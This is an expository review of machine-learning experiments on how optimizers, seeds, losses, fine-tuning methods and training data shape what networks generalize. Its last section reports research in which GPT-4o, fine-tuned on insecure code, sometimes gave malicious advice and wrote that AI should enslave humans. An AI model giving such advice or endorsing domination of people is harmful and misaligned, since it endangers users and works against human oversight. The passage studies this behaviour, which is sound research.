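Liu and colleagues also used an adversarial algorithm that lowered the pretraining loss while adjusting the hidden layers to make probes for the new tasks fail. The table compares the result with ordinary training by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, for a model with 235 million weights. The last row uses no trained network, and its representation is the list of correct word probabilities.

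| Representation | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, 32-word phrases | Accuracy, 16-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss but give the worst accuracy on the new task. The theorem by Saunshi, Malladi and Arora does not apply here, because it assumes that a weighted sum of the true word probabilities can solve the new task, and no such sum works well. A linear classifier on the ordinary network's hidden features does much better, so something besides accurate word probabilities must have made those features useful.

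Liu and colleagues propose that the cause is a preference for flat minima. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so each batch still produces a nonzero gradient, and these random pushes keep the weights moving among settings that share the lowest loss. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, the covariance of the random pushes equals $H$, so they are strongest where the loss curves most. For a very small learning rate and one example per step, the weights drift according to

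$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4}\nabla_\Gamma \operatorname{Tr} H(\theta)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of minima and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the part of the gradient that runs along it. The trace $\operatorname{Tr} H$ adds up the curvature in all directions, so training drifts towards flatter minima. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface.

The measurements fit this account. On the task with 8-word phrases, the ordinary network had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To make traces comparable across sizes, the researchers copied each small network's weights into a larger architecture without changing its outputs. A large architecture can therefore represent the small networks' solutions, and it can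 also reach flatter ones.

The proof that flatness produces transfer covers only a toy language of opening and closing brackets. Every sentence has equal numbers of the two, and one bracket is hidden. A one-layer transformer can find the hidden bracket by counting, which takes two hidden units, or by combining many random units whose outputs largely cancel. Both solutions have zero loss, but cancellation raises the curvature, so the counting solution is the flattest. Its features also give the surplus of one bracket over the other in unbalanced strings. New output weights fitted to $n$ labelled strings predict this surplus with zero error with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$.

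Outside the toy language, the link between flatness and transfer is a correlation, and flatness can't be the whole cause. Rescaling a hidden unit and adjusting its outgoing weight to match changes the trace but not what the network computes. The adversarial algorithm also used labels from the new tasks, so its success shows that bad solutions exist but doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to find them. The comparisons of model size and training length are better evidence about ordinary training, but they can't be repeated on ordinary text because real language models are too far from their lowest possible loss.

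### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and algorithm can learn different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model pretrained to fill in hidden words. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. The task, from the MNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

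On new MNLI examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. This works for many MNLI pairs, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Across all pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, all runs scored between 93% and 98%, so the better runs weren't just rejecting more pairs of every kind.

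McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that training could equally well reach, so small accidents determine which one a network ends up in. A later analysis of the same 100 networks by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the runs relying on word overlap and the runs using syntax lie in separate basins, meaning that the loss rises between one group's weights and the other's.

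D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a predictor must use a misleading cue to do well on that distribution. Two identically trained networks should fail in the same way under a structural conflict, but they can fail differently under underspecification.

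They trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across runs, in percentage points. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
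| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

A network's rank on the ordinary test set was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted images. But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and the standard deviation between runs is 2.4. Most of the drop is common to all 50 networks and must come from the data, architecture or training method they share. The pattern is similar but less marked in the BERT runs, where even the best barely beat guessing on the difficult pairs.

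Calibration can differ too. The same researchers fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the seed. Two of these networks had nearly identical calibration curves on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different curves on images from a fifth type.

Some variation between seeds is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller size, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of test examples was only 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the trained networks. Noise of this size can't explain a range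 of 66 points on swapped sentences. Sampling noise matters more for small subgroups, and D'Amour and colleagues tested for it when they compared the accuracy of ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions on four skin types. Accuracy varied between networks by more than sampling noise would easily explain on only one skin type, and they call that result exploratory.

These experiments also count against using disagreement to estimate test error. On MNLI, pairs of BERT runs disagreed on 6.9% of examples, less than half their error rate of about 16%. The ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and misclassified 24%. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% and misclassified 74%. The equality between disagreement and test error that Jiang and colleagues proved for calibrated ensembles fails here, so these ensembles aren't calibrated in the required sense.

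### Better losses and worse frozen features

Changing the loss function gives more control than changing the seed. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, eight runs each. They then trained linear probes on the last hidden layer for eight other image datasets, and also fine-tuned the whole networks on them. The table shows six of the losses. The two middle columns give linear-probe accuracy on photographs of car models and dishes of food, and the last column gives the average accuracy after fine-tuning across all eight datasets.

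| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Food, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 72.7% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 73.4% | 86.3% |
| Penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 68.1% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 85.1% |
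| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 85.6% |

Ordinary cross-entropy has the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most useful frozen features. Class separation accounts for much of the pattern. To compute it, take the average cosine distance between two images of the same class, $\bar d_{\text{within}}$, and the average distance between any two images, $\bar d_{\text{total}}$. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

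If the features of images in the same class are 0.3 apart on average and those of images in general are 0.6 apart, class separation ($R^2$) is 0.5. A value of 1 means that all images of a class have features pointing in exactly the same direction. A network that pulls all sports cars together discards details that distinguish one car model from another. This doesn't hurt ImageNet accuracy, but a classifier for car models needs those details. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy with frozen features was −0.93.

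The nine losses differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied a single setting, the temperature in cosine softmax. This loss computes each logit as the cosine of the angle between the features and a class's weight vector, divided by the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 leaves ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rises from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy at classifying car models from frozen features falls from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is the closest match in the study, and ImageNet accuracy cannot explain the difference in transfer.

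Fine-tuning nearly removes the effect. The best loss beat ordinary cross-entropy by only 0.2 points on average, which wasn't statistically significant, although cosine softmax stayed about a point behind. This is probably because the losses change only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially anyway. Someone who plans to fine-tune can therefore mostly ignore the choice among these losses.

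The result can be reconciled with Galanti and colleagues' account of neural collapse, in which tight clusters help a network learn new classes. Their argument depends on tight clusters for the new classes, while Kornblith and colleagues measured the clusters of the pretraining classes. One set of clusters can tighten while the other loosens, as happened when Galanti and colleagues added training classes.

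Class separation does help when the new task has the same classes as the old one. When the researchers used the networks' features to relearn the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images the networks hadn't trained on, the more separated features did better. A dataset of pet photographs, in which 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, was a partial exception to the general pattern. The evidence comes from moderately sized supervised image classifiers, so the trade-off may be weaker after pretraining on far more classes.

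Most of these losses also raised accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet, so the same change improved test accuracy and robustness while making frozen features less useful for other tasks. This pattern is hard to explain if test accuracy, robustness and transfer all have a single cause.

### Fine-tuning and linear probing from one network

The method used to adapt a pretrained network also matters. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning every weight with training only a new last layer, starting from the same pretrained features. The paper tests both methods on ten distribution shifts, such as training on satellite images from North America and testing on images from Africa and Europe. It also tests a two-step method that trains the last layer first and then fine-tunes every weight.

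| Method | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two methods differ by about 2 points on the original distribution, so they aren't an exact match. Fine-tuning and the two-step method match more closely on CIFAR-10, where they reached 97.3% and 97.5%. On STL, another collection of photographs of the same kinds of object, they reached 82.4% and 90.7%.

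A small example shows how fine-tuning can do damage. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is what the task needs. The last layer multiplies this feature by a weight $v$ that starts at 0. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$. If only $v$ can change, training sets it to 1, and the network's output is correct for every input.

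Fine-tuning also changes $b_1$, but not $b_2$, because an input that is always zero produces no gradient. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ at its starting value of −1 and stops when $vb_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The network now computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. If training sets $v$ to 1 first, the loss is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the weights don't change.

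Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning from a random last layer has a positive error on shifted data throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. They checked this on real networks by using the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3% but still trailed the last-layer method, which reached 67.1%.

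Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. In the toy example, features outside the training data don't move at all. In a ResNet-50 classifier of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The first figure is larger, as the theory predicts, but only by about an eighth. The success of the two-step method is better evidence, since the theory predicted it.

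The advantage of training only the last layer depends on a large shift and good pretrained features. On CIFAR-10.1, which was designed to closely resemble CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and last-layer training scored 82.7%. Fine-tuning could also score higher under a larger shift when the pretrained features were older and weaker.

### Useful features that the last layer underweights

Even if fine-tuning damages features, a fine-tuned network that fails under shift can often be fixed by changing how it uses the features it already has. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 240 of the 4,795 standard training pictures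 break this pattern.

They trained ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on versions of the data in which bird and background were correlated to different degrees. They report accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures, both on the usual composites and with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training pictures with the usual background | Worst group, composites | Worst group, grey background |
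|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| None (grey backgrounds only) | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data had no birds on the wrong background, and it does worse than chance on such pictures. Yet it recognizes birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned features for the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

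ImageNet contains many birds, so pretraining might have supplied those features. The researchers therefore also trained smaller networks from random weights on pictures made of two halves. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% right in the worst group. A linear classifier trained on their last convolutional layer could still classify the lower half well when it showed clothing or other digits, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the label only 99% of the time, a linear classifier worked for cars and trucks too.

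Their remedy is to keep the network and retrain only its last layer on a small held-out set in which the correlation doesn't hold. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with far less computation. The impossibility argument about cows and camels still applies, because the balanced set supplies the missing information about which cue to trust, and someone has to know the misleading cue to collect that set. Kirichenko and colleagues also acknowledge earlier artificial examples in which networks failed to represent a predictive feature, and retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network doesn't represent.

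The finding is compatible with feature distortion, because the last layer of Kumar's networks is fit only to the original distribution, whereas Kirichenko's is retrained on examples that break the correlation. In the toy model with $x_1$ and $x_2$, even retraining on such examples wouldn't fully repair the damage, because a single weight can't undo a change in the ratio of $b_1$ to $b_2$. A real last layer can compensate more because it has thousands of features to combine.

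### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

In the experiments so far, the models being compared had about the same original loss or accuracy. With language models, more pretraining can improve the base model but make it worse after instruction tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call this catastrophic overtraining and trace it to the model becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same change to the weights, from fine-tuning or another source, does more damage.

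*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found similar fragility. It disturbs training runs slightly and measures the barrier, which is the rise in loss between the weights of the original and disturbed runs. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models, but could make it less stable in BERT models and in OLMo fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

The damage also depends on how fine-tuning is done. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested OLMo-1B checkpoints from several stages of pretraining. Overtraining caused more degradation when fine-tuning switched abruptly to instruction data than when it moved gradually from the old loss to the new one. Mixing some pretraining text into the instruction data throughout also helped. Since more gradual fine-tuning from the same weights gives a better result, the longer-trained checkpoints can't simply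 have lost what the new task needs.

These findings seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which longer training led to flatter minima and better features. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes overtraining to sharper curvature, which appears when engineers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up in the runs where they tracked flatness over time. Their models had also reached the lowest possible loss, and they tracked accuracy with probes that didn't change the pretrained weights, so sensitivity to weight changes couldn't have lowered accuracy. No single experiment has varied all these conditions together. The 2% result and the loss-smoothing experiments both come from a model with a billion weights, so they don't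 show how large the effect is in the much bigger models that companies deploy.

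## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can also change the training data while keeping the architecture, loss and optimizer fixed, then look for changes in behaviour that don't obviously follow from the new data. The change can be as simple as mislabelling some images of dogs.

### Label noise that reappears on new images

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labeled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set as cats and trained a ResNet until it fit every label, including the wrong ones. On new images, the network labeled roughly 30% of dogs as cats and classified the other classes normally.

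The network reproduces the mixture of labels in its training data, even though low test loss doesn't require this and it makes the network less accurate. Nothing visible separates the relabelled dogs from the others, so the most accurate answer for any dog is "dog". On new data with the same label noise, always answering "dog" would be wrong for 30% of dogs, while answering "cat" for an arbitrary 30% of them would be wrong for $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$.

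In another version of the experiment, the only labels were "animal" and "object", and 30% of cats were labeled "object". Only 3% of all training labels were wrong, and the labels did not identify which animals were cats. A WideResNet still classified about 30% of new cats as objects, while its classification of other animals was largely unaffected.

Nakkiran and Bansal call the general pattern distributional generalization. Take any function $T(x, \hat y)$ with values between 0 and 1 that depends on an input and the network's answer to it. The network $f$ generalizes with respect to $T$ if

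$$E_{\text{train}}[T(x, f(x))] \approx E_{\text{test}}[T(x, f(x))]$$

Ordinary generalization is the case where $T$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Setting $T$ to 1 only when the network labels a dog as a cat gives the result above.

Their feature calibration conjecture predicts which functions $T$ this works for. Let $L(x)$ sort inputs into groups, such as dogs and everything else. $L$ is a distinguishable feature with error $\varepsilon$ if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of examples labelled by group, puts new inputs in the right group with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For a network that fits its training labels exactly, the conjecture is that on new data

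$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx_\varepsilon (L(x), y)$$

This means that the probability of any event involving the group and the label differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the network's answers and the data. Suppose a ResNet can pick out dogs with an error of $\varepsilon = 2\%$. Relabelled dogs are 3% of all images, so the conjecture allows the dogs that the network calls cats to be 1% to 5% of new images. Dogs are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so this is 10% to 50% of dogs. The network actually calls about 30% of dogs cats, which is much closer to the 30% that were relabelled than the conjecture requires.

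The pattern also appeared without label noise. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, gets 56.5% of images right, but it recognizes dogs as dogs almost every time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet classifies 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, although it is often wrong about which ones. When Nakkiran and Bansal made some CIFAR-10 classes ten times larger than others, classifiers with test errors from 9% to 41% all predicted each class about as often as it occurred in the data.

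The conjecture has limits. A plain fully connected network doesn't reproduce the noise on cats, because it can't tell cats from dogs well enough even with correct labels. Neither does a ResNet whose training is stopped early, because it hasn't yet fitted the wrong labels. But throughout training, the ResNet's pattern of errors on new images resembles its pattern on the training images, which suggests a broader rule that nobody has stated precisely.

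Ensembles are a more serious exception, since many of them fit their training data well. If each of many networks labels a given dog a cat with probability 0.3, the majority vote is almost always "dog". The ensemble is therefore more accurate than its members but doesn't reproduce the distribution of labels.

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture only for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If this classifier can learn the groups, the new input and its neighbour belong to the same group with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The neighbour's label is a random draw from the labels in its group, so the classifier reproduces the group's label noise. The proof also assumes that the neighbours of random new inputs are distributed like random inputs. Deep networks may behave in a similarly local way, but this is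 an unproved intuition.

Minimizing a proper loss doesn't explain the result, because a network with calibrated probabilities would give each dog about 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", so its top answer would always be "dog". The result also appears in decision trees and other methods that don't minimize a proper loss. The pattern depends on fitting the training labels exactly, which a language model can't do in a single pass over text whose next word is uncertain.

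### Images with labels that look wrong

In those experiments, the wrong labels were noise. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built training sets in which every label looked wrong to a person. Networks trained on these sets still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

The experiment uses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that they look the same to a person but a network misclassifies them. The researchers picked a target class for each training image, adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog could now have the label "cat". The researchers then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

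In one version, the target class was random. In the other, each class had its own fixed new label, so all dogs, for instance, were labeled as cats. A network trained on the second version that learned only the features people can see would call unaltered dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test sets of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

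| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the right class in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and it is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $E[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst alteration $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

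$$E\Bigl[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x + \delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Ordinary training does not reward a classifier for using robust features. Suppose the shape of the ears identifies the animal in 90% of photographs, and a faint texture identifies it in 95%. A classifier that can use only one of them makes fewer errors with the texture. If an attacker can reverse the texture without visibly changing the picture, the texture classifier's accuracy under attack falls to zero, while the ear classifier's stays at 90%. The ordinary training objective doesn't include attacks, so it favours the texture. The objective in adversarial training, the worst-case training that Barak described, includes them.

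The researchers also showed that changing the data can give some robustness without changing the objective. They used an adversarially trained network to build a new training image for each original. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last-layer features matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy and substantial robustness on the standard test set. When they repeated the procedure with features from an ordinary network, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The method therefore still needs a robust network to determine which features to remove.

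Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The researchers had used a ResNet-50 to make the set with fixed wrong labels, and they trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

One objection is that the altered images might contain some robust information about their new labels. Gabriel Goh found that this information accounts for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the result with fixed wrong labels, because the visible features in that experiment point to the wrong class.

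Another objection is that non-robust features explain only some adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Removing all non-robust features from a dataset would not necessarily remove these bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that there could be other causes, so the disagreement is about how much of the problem non-robust features explain.

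*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they are as useful as other image features, a network should learn good representations from them alone. This is a harder test than accuracy on the original labels, and a feature could pass one and fail the other, just as some losses improve ImageNet accuracy but make frozen features worse for other tasks.

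### The source of CLIP's robustness

A larger and more varied training set can help a model handle natural changes in the data, such as a switch from photographs to sketches. The best-known case is CLIP, a family of image models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. Its contrastive loss trains it to match each image with its own caption instead of with another view of the same image. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match.

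Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set, but CLIP loses only about 6. CLIP also has high effective robustness, meaning it does better on shifted data than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. Models trained on these images with the captions and CLIP's loss had about the same effective robustness as models trained on them with ordinary class labels, and neither type came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the language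 half of OpenAI's trained model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They then removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images with English text, on which CLIP training does give robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone with an ordinary contrastive loss, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and text. The two had similar effective robustness.

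Other contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Changing the prompt wording had no real effect either. Earlier work found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which is evidence against the number of images being the cause. That leaves the kind of images in the training set as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them by hand.

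This doesn't show which property of the images matters. CLIP might do well on sketches only because the web contains pictures almost identical to the test sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the images in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP got 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of those with no similar training image.

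That correlation could arise because common sketches are easier, so the researchers removed images from the training data and retrained CLIP. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

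A year later, some of the same researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion when they removed a whole visual style instead of individual images (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. They then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of mostly natural images and seven of mostly renditions.

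| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost nearly half its accuracy on them. The sorting that removed renditions also discarded millions of ambiguous images, which might have helped the model trained on the random sample. But putting renditions back without the ambiguous images (middle row) restored almost all the lost accuracy. All three models did about equally well on natural images, so accuracy there couldn't have predicted the difference. The relative loss on renditions was stable for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

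The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. For a test sketch of a dog, the 2023 experiment removed the closest training images but could leave sketches of cats, chairs and other dogs. The later study examined a version of LAION from which the 2023 experiment had removed close matches to all six of its test sets, and still found at least 11 million renditions. CLIP can therefore recognize a sketch without having trained on a near-copy of it, but it does much worse if it has trained on no renditions at all. The 2023 paper left open whether CLIP recognizes sketches of dogs by combining what it learns from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

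The later result limits what Fang and colleagues' finding shows about robustness. A varied training set helps largely because it includes examples of the styles in the test sets, so much of CLIP's apparent generalization to renditions comes from having seen similar styles in training. There is still some generalization to new styles, since 22% is far better than guessing, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural images also kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on shifted sets of photographs, such as those with unusual viewpoints.

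### Loss on one text collection and loss on another

For language models, the corresponding question is how the loss on one kind of text relates to the loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. As a model trains, its losses on two datasets fall together and trace out a curve. If $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on datasets $x$ and $y$, the curve is approximately

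$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given pretraining data can reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The researchers changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the original curve.

Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from The Pile, a text collection, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made little difference, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and the optimizer settings had almost no effect.

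The table compares models with about 420 million weights after about 8 billion training tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a general web collection. The web-text column shows the average loss over five collections. The last two columns show the loss on the correct answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

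| Pretraining text | Model | Web text | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on web text, but the one trained on C4 has more than twice the loss on exam answers and a slightly lower loss on everyday scenes. Switching between Llama and Mamba changes the results much less. The training text therefore affects which tasks improve as the general loss falls.

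This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models had better features than smaller ones at the same pretraining loss. However, Liu and colleagues probed the hidden layers of models at the lowest possible loss, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the output probabilities of models that were still far from it.

Similar losses also don't guarantee similar abilities. One Mamba model followed the curve on a set of difficult science questions without doing better than chance. The rule about architecture may also have exceptions. Some existing models that use the same weights to read and predict tokens deviated from the expected curve, though the researchers did not test whether the shared weights were the reason. They also mention a method of growing a model's depth during training that changes how loss relates to task accuracy.

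### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning data can also change behaviour that the developers wanted to leave alone. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes, which the answers didn't mention. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

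In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code in general wasn't responsible. Fine-tuning on the original insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. It matters whether the code harms an unsuspecting user. A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently from all of these models.

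*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusals, in which fine-tuning makes a model more willing to grant harmful requests. It proposes comparing each fine-tuned model with the original model and with a control fine-tuned on matched harmless data. Without these comparisons, a low safety score could reflect behaviour the model already had or a general loss of ability.

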